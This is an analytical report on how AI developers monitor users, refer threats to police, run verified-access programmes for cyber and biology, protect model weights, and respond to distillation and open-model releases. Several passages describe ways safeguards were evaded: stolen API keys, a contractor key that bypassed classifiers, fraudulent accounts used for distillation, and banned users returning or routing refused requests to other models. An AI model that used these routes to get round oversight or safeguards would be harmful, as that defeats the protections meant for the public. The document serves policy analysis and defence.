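When cloud companies resell an AI model, the records of its use are split between companies. Amazon holds the records for Claude on Bedrock, and Google holds those for the version of Claude it manages, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. If Anthropic bans someone from its own service, it can't search Amazon's records to see whether the same person has opened an account there.

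### Reading honest people's conversations

Monitoring affects far more honest users than attackers. In Greenblatt's example, staff would read something from nearly one in ten people who sent 100 harmless requests. Greenblatt thought developers could remove some personal information before review. He also compared a request to a powerful model with an email to a contractor, which the sender knows another person will read. The comparison fits a company's technical questions better than a person's questions to a chatbot about an illness or a marriage.

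People also need to know what might lead to a review. In 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others, and that the company might tell the police about an imminent threat. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*, criticised this description as short and vague, and objected that users still couldn't tell which conversations would qualify. She also thought the monitoring contradicted OpenAI's position in a copyright lawsuit, where it cited users' privacy as a reason not to hand over chat logs.

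Anything a developer stores for safety is also available for other purposes. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Automatic deletion after 30 days limits this risk. Keeping data longer would help investigators but expose honest users more.

A developer could make the trade-off easier to judge by publishing how many accounts its staff read, how many they ban, and how many bans they reverse on appeal. Those numbers would show how many honest users the system affects without revealing what triggers an alert.

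### When a company calls the police

The clearest evidence on police referrals comes from threats of ordinary violence. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a Canadian user's ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed and banned it but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that this was because staff saw no credible and imminent plan. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that Canadian police accused the user of killing eight people and injuring about 25 in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026.

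The user had also opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the suspect's name became public. The monitors had worked as intended in June 2025, but the later referral decision and the enforcement of the ban had both failed.

OpenAI's employees had already disagreed about when to involve the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relayed a Wall Street Journal account of a meeting where investigators argued for many more than the usual 15 to 30 referrals a year. The company's lawyers wanted more privacy for users. OpenAI also warned that an unexpected police visit could distress a young person and their family.

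OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, and a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for staff to treat a threat as imminent. O'Leary wrote that the company would now report the account it banned in 2025. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that OpenAI gave no baseline for the new figure. If the Journal's figure counts the same kind of referral, the rate of referrals has risen more than 25-fold.

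That increase doesn't show that OpenAI is finding more dangerous people, because OpenAI also lowered its standard for a referral. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The report would be much more useful if it included how often police found a real danger.

Some referrals lead police to someone who poses no apparent threat. In December 2026, South Korean police searched a man's home for explosives after Anthropic told the FBI that he had threatened in a chat to bomb the company's headquarters. They found nothing dangerous, and the man said he was joking because he was angry at Claude's answers, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). The search may still have been reasonable, since Anthropic couldn't tell from the chat whether he was serious.

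The standard for referral matters even more for biological weapons. A project might take months, and the person might never mention a victim or a date, so a company that waits for an imminent threat could wait too long. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, allows disclosure that is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. This wording could cover a slow project, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion.

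Calling the police would be less useful in cases like the five biology projects. The FBI can't simply arrest a scientist in another country, and the local authorities may be paying for the research. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with government authorities, who may be able to use them for diplomacy or defence even if they can't prosecute anyone.

### Telling other companies

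The platform in the chikungunya case sent a competitor's model sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could therefore see the requests it blocked but not the answers the scientists got elsewhere. It shared its findings with the other AI companies affected, as it did in several of its weapons and fraud investigations.

Developers need to share warnings about misusers because an attacker who splits work between them weakens any system that looks for repeated warning signs. Suppose an attacker divides 100 harmful requests equally among four developers, each of which flags 5% of harmful requests and investigates a user after three flags. Each developer has about a 13% chance of reaching three flags. The chance that at least one of them investigates is 42%, compared with 88% if a single developer received all the requests. If one of the four does investigate and stop the attacker,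 the attacker still has three accounts unless that developer warns the others.

Companies can sometimes help each other find misusers without exchanging conversations. They can share traces such as network addresses, payment details or the names of fake businesses, and each can search its own records for a match. Anthropic has published such traces for several hacking groups, and it gave Apple and Google details of a network of deceptive dating apps that used Claude. Because other companies can check the traces independently, one developer's mistaken suspicion is less likely to lock an honest customer out everywhere.

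However, matching traces would not settle most of the biology cases. Another company might confirm that it serves the same virologist and still not know any better what the research is for. If it bans the virologist because Anthropic did, a legitimate scientist could lose access to several models over one company's guess.

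## Giving verified users wider access

Suppose someone asks a model to test whether a newly published software flaw would let an intruder reach a hospital's patient records. The request is routine if it comes from the hospital's own security team, but alarming if it comes from an unidentified person who opened an account yesterday. Because both might use the same wording, a classifier can't distinguish between them.

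Verifying users helps a developer estimate how likely a request is to come from a criminal. Suppose that one in 100 unknown accounts making the hospital request belongs to a criminal, but only one in 10,000 accounts belonging to verified security teams does. Refusing everyone would turn away 99 honest users for each criminal in the first group and 9,999 in the second. The developer could reasonably refuse the first group and help the second. Trusted access programmes do this by giving verified users abilities that the developer withholds from the public.

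### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI's programme for security work is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program. Both begin with an application and a know-your-customer check. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical passport, driving licence or similar document, and may also ask for a live selfie, which makes it harder to use someone else's ID. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

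Applicants then explain what they do and how they will use the model. Anthropic also wants proof for riskier work. For example, an in-house team that stages mock attacks has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of its experience, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, for instance in a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

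The next step is to make the account hard to steal. OpenAI requires individuals to register at least one hardware security key and to sign in with a key or another approved method. The key is a small physical device that a thief can't copy by tricking its owner into revealing a password. Passwords and codes sent by text message no longer work on these accounts. Members who don't comply go back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

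Approved users still get the standard safeguards in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, unless they switch Daybreak on. Companies can limit access to particular employees and projects.

Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic requires members to accept data retention unless they have an exemption, and its staff normally review what the automated checks flag. Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support this kind of review, so few of its customers can join. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

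### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals. Security teams that needed more access could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to examine compiled programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

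Many defenders still complained about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. In August, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser safeguards for tasks such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models for authorised mock attacks and for developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

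By November 2026, the difference between the tiers had grown. Only Red users, not Blue users, had looser safeguards on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models. Individuals can normally apply only for Blue, so they get the same safeguards as the public on OpenAI's strongest general models. OpenAI says it is working to extend Blue to Astra. Even organisations with Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model.

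### What the completion rates measure

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often different models completed requests for advanced security work, such as getting around a login check or gaining extra privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of these requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available with Red access, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

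Blue hardly raised the figure because it removes only the separate filters, and the model itself still refuses many advanced requests. Blue may still be useful to defenders, since the test covers work that OpenAI mostly reserves for Red.

OpenAI's own test measures only the model's willingness to help, so a model that helped every criminal who asked would score 100%. For readers to judge safety, OpenAI would also have to report how often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses requests that are unacceptable even from a Red customer.

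A high score also doesn't mean that the model is better at the work. In OpenAI's other tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter reports. Much of what Red offers is permission to use skills the general model already has.

The completion rates also show that a developer can lose much of the protection from its standard safeguards if its identity check approves even a small share of criminals. Suppose 1,000 criminals each send 100 requests like those in the test. Under standard safeguards, they get about 1,500 answers in total. If 16 of them obtain Red access, the total doubles to about 3,000, although in practice monitoring might stop some of the 16 before they have sent all their requests.

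### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and makers of critical software in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. A draft announcement made public by accident had warned that the model was far ahead of others in cyber abilities (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

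In June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers in place, and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a programme that more organisations could apply to join, but an executive told Axios there was no clear timeline, according to *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). US export controls then interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations after the government approved.

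Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, again only to a set of US organisations at first. At the time, the Cyber Verification Program covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. Defenders whom Anthropic had not chosen for Glasswing had by then waited about six months for a standard way to apply.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Limits |
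|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding and fixing flaws, malware analysis, incident response | Standard safeguards on the strongest general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks, exploit development | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Individual approval covers one person |
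| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks, exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks on systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; US government takes part in reviews |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access reviews. It has no target time for Specialized Access.

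### Which biology programmes have opened

Biologists waited longer for Mythos than Anthropic's Glasswing partners did. By late August 2026, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in a programme developed with the US government. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic called this the Life Sciences Verification Program and said it expected to open enrolment soon. Researchers could apply by November.

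OpenAI has several routes to wider access. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an earlier arrangement that gave select institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocked help with weapons. Organisations can now apply for looser safeguards on OpenAI's general-purpose models through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

OpenAI manages access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, separately. Particle.news' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-Rosalind, a Biology Model for Early-Stage Research* reported that the first version was for qualified US customers. OpenAI then opened a biodefence programme to qualified applicants worldwide, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. One early participant screens orders for synthetic DNA, and OpenAI has extended access to an international coalition that develops vaccines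 against epidemics. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reported that OpenAI pays for access for the developers it selects.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that it was making models and agents available to trusted partners for preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported more than 15 partnerships over the previous year. The work includes designing vaccines, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. Google Cloud reported that a separate programme for all 17 US National Laboratories began with an AI research assistant.

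| Programme | Who it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers | Taking applications by November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Taking applications |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of defences against outbreaks | Taking applications worldwide |
| Google DeepMind, trusted partners | Researchers, governments and biosecurity groups | Operating through partnerships |

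Similar controls could apply to the design tools that biologists use alongside language models. Carter and Butchello (2026) set out an approach in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit.

Developers can also limit the damage from a mistaken approval by granting access separately for each field. Anthropic's cyber programme leaves its biology safeguards in place, so a criminal who poses as a security tester gains no extra help with biological viruses.

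### Did defenders use their head start?

Attackers will probably get similar abilities eventually, from another company's model or one they can run themselves. If defenders get these abilities first, they can fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives this as the purpose of Glasswing, and OpenAI gives a similar reason for Daybreak.

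The number of flaws that a model finds is a poor measure of success. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. The flaws could let a user gain extra privileges, and the company was still working with others to fix them. The number of fixes is a better measure. In April, OpenAI said that Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, had contributed to over 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity problems. However, that figure doesn't show how many customers installed the fixes or how many of the flaws other tools would have found anyway.

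Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws, and developers fix 600 before attackers get a similar model. If 70% of affected computers install each fix in time, the head start removes only 42% of the danger, assuming that every flaw is equally serious and equally widespread. Computers without the fixes may even be in more danger, because attackers can use a published fix to work out where the flaw is. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

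Researchers could test how much defenders gained from having Mythos Preview first. When a model as capable becomes freely available, they could run it on versions of important software from before April 2026, then check how many of the flaws it finds were fixed in later versions and how quickly users installed those versions. If most of the flaws were still present on most computers, defenders gained little from early access. Comparing break-ins at Glasswing members with those at other organisations would be less reliable, because Anthropic didn't choose the members at random.

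A head start may also be short. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, though less often than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, but defenders could no longer count on Mythos Preview being far ahead.

### Large firms first

A developer that decides who gets the best defensive tools also affects which security companies succeed. Axios headlined one story "Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers". OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the company's partners. A small competitor without access might lose customers to them even if its staff are just as good.

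The conditions also favour established organisations. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply evidence of recent work. A talented tester working alone can't qualify. In its biology terms, OpenAI asks for controls against insider misuse, including a named person responsible for them. A university can usually arrange this more easily than a laboratory with three employees, and an independent biologist has no organisation to apply on behalf of.

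Access also depends on location. The first version of GPT-Rosalind went to US customers, and Mythos 5.1 went first to US organisations. OpenAI also offered GPT-Rosalind to selected US and allied government partners. A hospital in a country with poor relations with the US may face the same criminals as a US hospital, but it will probably wait longer for help. Developers have some reason for caution, because they find it harder to verify foreign organisations and may need the US government's approval.

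OpenAI replied to the fairness objection in April by promising clear, objective criteria and more automated checks. It said it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Willison (2026), an independent software developer, pointed out that people who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to submit an additional application. Daybreak's current criteria also include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. That could help a volunteer who maintains widely used software, but it leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion and may favour firms with many customers.

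Both companies also try to share the benefits of their models without giving everyone access. OpenAI lets its partners use its model on behalf of their customers, and Anthropic lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits for defensive security work.

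These measures do more for a small clinic that wants its security flaws fixed than for an independent researcher who wants to investigate a new kind of flaw. The researcher needs to ask the model questions directly. Anthropic's Defense Access now gives individuals a way to do this with Mythos, a substantial improvement on Glasswing, but it excludes the offensive testing that some of them do. If the companies published approval rates and waiting times by country and size of organisation, outsiders could check whether access is becoming fairer.

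### Stolen accounts, insiders and resale

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. VKTR, a technology publication, ran a headline about reports that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's restricted model within days of its launch. ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen keys for three weeks. Keys that expired after seven days would have cut that short, unless the thieves could steal new ones.

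Anthropic accepts keys that last up to seven days for Defense Access, but plans to stop on 15 December 2026. Its higher tiers already require customers to turn such keys off. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has approved, so a thief with a stolen login would also need to work from inside the customer's network.

None of this stops an employee who already has access from misusing the model. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher tiers and limits the number of users, which gives an employer fewer people to watch. OpenAI asks biology customers to review access regularly and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These measures depend on the employer and would do little if the employer itself wanted to misuse the model.

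Partners might also resell access, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did with ordinary Claude accounts. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell access or connect the model to products for outside users. Companies that want to serve customers have to join its partner programme and keep control of the model themselves. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. A security firm's staff may use Claude for a customer, but the customer can't send prompts or see raw answers.

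Anthropic argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a person who can only receive a patch or a security alert can't steer the model towards an attack. This is a good reason to offer such narrow products more widely. But a list of flaws in someone else's code can also help an attacker, so the product has to check whose code it is scanning as well as limit what it returns.

### What a verified name can't prove

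Verifying a user's identity with a passport doesn't reveal what they intend to do. OpenAI requires a biology customer's purpose to fit their institution's mission, but some of the scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases might have met that condition.

OpenAI replies that identity is only one of several signals, along with how people use the model and how much access they have. Anthropic similarly keeps some limits in every tier, including bans on extortion and on any request with a stated malicious purpose. But such limits would not have shown what the research in the biology cases was for.

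Verification makes other safeguards work better. On an ordinary service, a banned attacker might need only a new email address to return. With a reliable identity check, each new account requires another person's documents and may also require another hardware key. The developer also knows whom to report if it finds evidence of a crime.

Monitors can also compare a user's later requests with the purpose the user stated. If a hospital's security team has permission to test its own network and starts asking about a bank's, the developer has a reason to investigate, even if each request would be normal for a professional tester. The comparison is much less useful for a virologist whose approved research is itself dual-use.

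## Stolen, copied and openly released models

A classifier can block only the requests that reach it. Someone who runs an equally capable model on their own computers sends nothing to the developer, so the developer cannot screen the requests, keep records of them or close an account. The effects of refusal training are stored in the model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. The effects of filtering the training data last longer, though further training can undo those too.

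An attacker might get such a model because someone stole its weights, another company trained its own model on the original's answers (distillation), or a developer published the weights for anyone to download (open release).

| Route | What the attacker can run | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The developer's exact model | The developer, through security |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | The developer, in part |
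| Open release | Another developer's model | That other developer, or its government |

Theft of a model's weights is worse than unauthorised use of the service, because the developer cannot cut off access to a stolen copy. In 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could do so because the model had never left its control.

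### Which thieves the defences should stop

RAND's five-level scale rates the protection of model weights by the strongest attacker the defences should stop. The table compares this scale with the ASL-3 security standard described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The match is approximate because Anthropic lists types of attacker, not RAND levels.

| RAND level | Strongest attacker the defences should stop | Does ASL-3 cover them? |
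|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Yes |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Yes, except insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | Only broad campaigns that don't single out Anthropic |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | No |

ASL-3 also does not cover attacks by about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It makes an exception for insiders, including the employees best placed to steal the weights.

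Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to meet the standard. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes a second. At one megabyte a second, copying would take 23 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and expected to tighten them.

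Another control requires employees who need the model weights to sign in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their access expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software, and companies that host the models must provide equivalent protection.

In 2025 Anthropic excluded targeted attacks by states because it expected further tests to confirm that Claude Opus 4 would add little to a state's ability to do harm. That was plausible for Opus 4 but is much less so for Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 is restricted, but the public model, Fable 5, has the same weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5 would also get Mythos 5. According to a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing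 clusters.

### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the rating, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

There is better evidence for the broader conclusion that neither company can reliably keep out a capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that the companies did not fully meet level 3. Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that its defences were insufficient against advanced state hackers and sophisticated insiders, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed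 Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputed the rating in its reply. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for more investment and described protecting the strongest models as a national security problem that companies and governments have to solve together. OpenAI, which did not reply immediately, said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection.

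An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers, according to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. The newspaper's report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

Rosen said that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more carefully and give fewer employees access. All of this slows research. Isolation is especially difficult for a company that sells a service, because the computers that hold the weights also have to answer millions of requests from the internet. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more. Without such a rule, a company that secures its weights properly may fall behind less careful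 competitors.

### 151 million exchanges

Distillation doesn't require breaking into a developer's systems. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors covertly distilling its models through accounts with false identities.

Anthropic alleges that operators affiliated with Alibaba had over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to help train Alibaba's Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it takes to reach an answer, because a model can learn more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Anthropic attributes another 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot, and over 12 million in two weeks to DeepSeek.

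Anthropic's earlier figure for Alibaba was much lower. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added. The daily average rose from about 640,000 to 1.6 million, either because the campaign grew or because Anthropic later traced more traffic to Alibaba.

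The Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the June allegation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of distillation too.

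On 8 September, US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Anthropic published its 151 million figure the day after the ministry spoke.

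Only Anthropic has the full records, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise the Chinese laboratories and close loopholes that give them access to advanced chips. The US agencies' advisory supports the general accusation but not the number.

The main misuse concern is that a copied model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. If so, a classifier that blocks only dangerous answers can't fully prevent a copy from gaining these abilities.

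Classifiers can still make copying a model's capabilities harder, but copiers can switch to another capable model with weaker protection. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

Anthropic now makes Claude summarise its reasoning, so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training, and requires suspicious accounts to verify their identity. It has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation campaigns.

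### How far behind are open models?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use them or take them back. The value of safeguards on closed models therefore depends partly on how long an openly released model takes to match the best closed one.

That lag differs from one skill to another. In November 2026 Alibaba claimed that its Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, so by its own account Alibaba caught up in coding in less than three months. But Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max and promised to release only smaller versions, so the lag for models that anyone can download is probably longer.

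Alibaba's decision matters because Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models. The company also strengthened the new model's security after several incidents raised concerns about the use of open models in cyberattacks, and Tencent and Moonshot had made similar moves. If the leading Chinese developers keep their best models closed, open models could fall further behind the best closed ones even while those developers catch up with their US competitors.

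Coding scores are weak evidence of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which also require finding a way through an unfamiliar network and recovering from mistakes. The lag in cyberattack skills could be longer if safeguards stop other developers from copying them, as they did in Zhipu's case.

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If open models follow the same trend three months behind, they can handle tasks about 64% as long as the best closed models can. At six months behind, the figure is 41%, and at a year it is 17%. The strongest closed models later exceeded the trend, so the gap could be larger.

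### What a few months are worth

Suppose a developer's safeguards turn away 90 of 100 attackers, and all 90 switch to an open model that is 60% as useful to them. If the closed model gives each attacker one unit of help, the ten who get through receive 10 units and the others receive 54. The total falls from 100 to 64, so safeguards that stop 90% of attackers reduce the help attackers get by only 36%. In general:

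reduction in help = share of attackers stopped × (1 − usefulness of the open model)

Here the closed model's usefulness is 1. If the open model becomes 90% as useful as the closed one, the reduction shrinks to 9%. If it becomes equally useful, the safeguards prevent nothing but still block requests from honest customers.

This is the best argument that safeguards only burden honest users. A virologist at a small laboratory might lose access to a model's help while a determined attacker downloads another model. Some evidence supports the worry that attackers will switch models. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case ran tests to make sure that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

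But attackers may value the best models. Although open models were already available, the operator of the same platform returned within days of a ban, and criminals stole keys to paid models. If open models had been just as useful to them, they would have had little reason to do either.

The delay also recurs if closed models keep improving. As long as open models stay six months behind, safeguards on closed models keep attackers six months behind the most capable models. This could prevent some damage from cybercrime each year, and defenders can use each delay to fix security flaws.

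The benefit of delaying open access to an ability that could help someone make biological weapons depends on how dangerous the ability is. Suppose open access creates a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Restricting the ability for six months avoids about one percentage point of risk, which would justify a lot of inconvenience for biologists. Once an open model has the ability, the 2% yearly risk begins, and no developer's classifier can remove it. The delay is most useful if governments and companies use it to build other defences.

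Safeguards are therefore easier to justify when they concentrate on what a closed model can do and open models can't. A developer could test the best open models whenever it revises its rules and relax a restriction once an open model gives equally good help. The tests should measure how useful the models are in practice as well as their exam scores.

### Screening DNA orders

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses, because they apply to the physical or technical steps that follow the model's advice. The best known in biology is DNA synthesis screening. When a laboratory orders a genetic sequence, the supplier compares it with sequences of concern and checks that the customer is legitimate before shipping. A supplier that screens properly will stop a dangerous order, however good the instructions the attacker got from a stolen or open model.

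Screening is not yet universal, and no US law requires it. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman were among the signers of an open letter asking for such a law, according to the Hindustan Times. They want it to cover makers of synthesis machines as well as DNA suppliers, and to require records of orders. Efforts to pass a law were still under way in November 2026.

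A legal duty to screen orders would matter because voluntary screening has the same weakness as voluntary safeguards on AI models. If nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for the tenth. Screening also puts suppliers at a cost disadvantage to competitors that don't screen.

Even universal screening could miss a sequence that resembles nothing on the supplier's list, and biological design tools may make such sequences easier to produce. Google DeepMind researchers have built a prototype called SynthID Bio, which puts a watermark into a protein's amino acid sequence, so the mark remains in the physical protein. This could help investigators recognise proteins designed with participating tools, but proteins designed with other tools would carry no mark.

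AI developers can support a screening law, give suppliers models that help assess unfamiliar sequences, and test whether their own design tools produce sequences that current screening would miss. They could share the test results with suppliers privately, because a public list of failures would help attackers.

### Fixing flaws before attackers find them

A software fix protects a computer from every attacker, including one with a stolen model. Its value depends on whether people install it before attackers find the flaw. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in January, the software's maker publishes a fix in March, and a hospital installs it in May. If no open model can find the same flaw until July, the hospital is safe from attackers using open models. If open models are only three months behind, one can find the flaw in April, and the hospital is exposed for a month.

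Early access for defenders, through programmes such as Glasswing, helps with the first part of this sequence. Developers can do more about the rest by sending software makers a tested fix with each flaw report, and by building tools that install fixes without breaking other systems.

Encryption poses a similar problem. In December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some encryption methods, though US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Major technology companies backed a faster move to stronger methods. Switching would protect future messages even if others make the same discoveries, but not encrypted data that a foreign intelligence service has already collected to decrypt later. AI developers can help by reporting such discoveries early to the people responsible for encryption standards and by guarding the details until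 others have switched.

### RAND's nine strategies

In August 2026 RAND published a report with nine strategies against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes four aims behind them, and AI developers can contribute to each.

| Aim | How it reduces the danger | What an AI developer can contribute |
|---|---|---|
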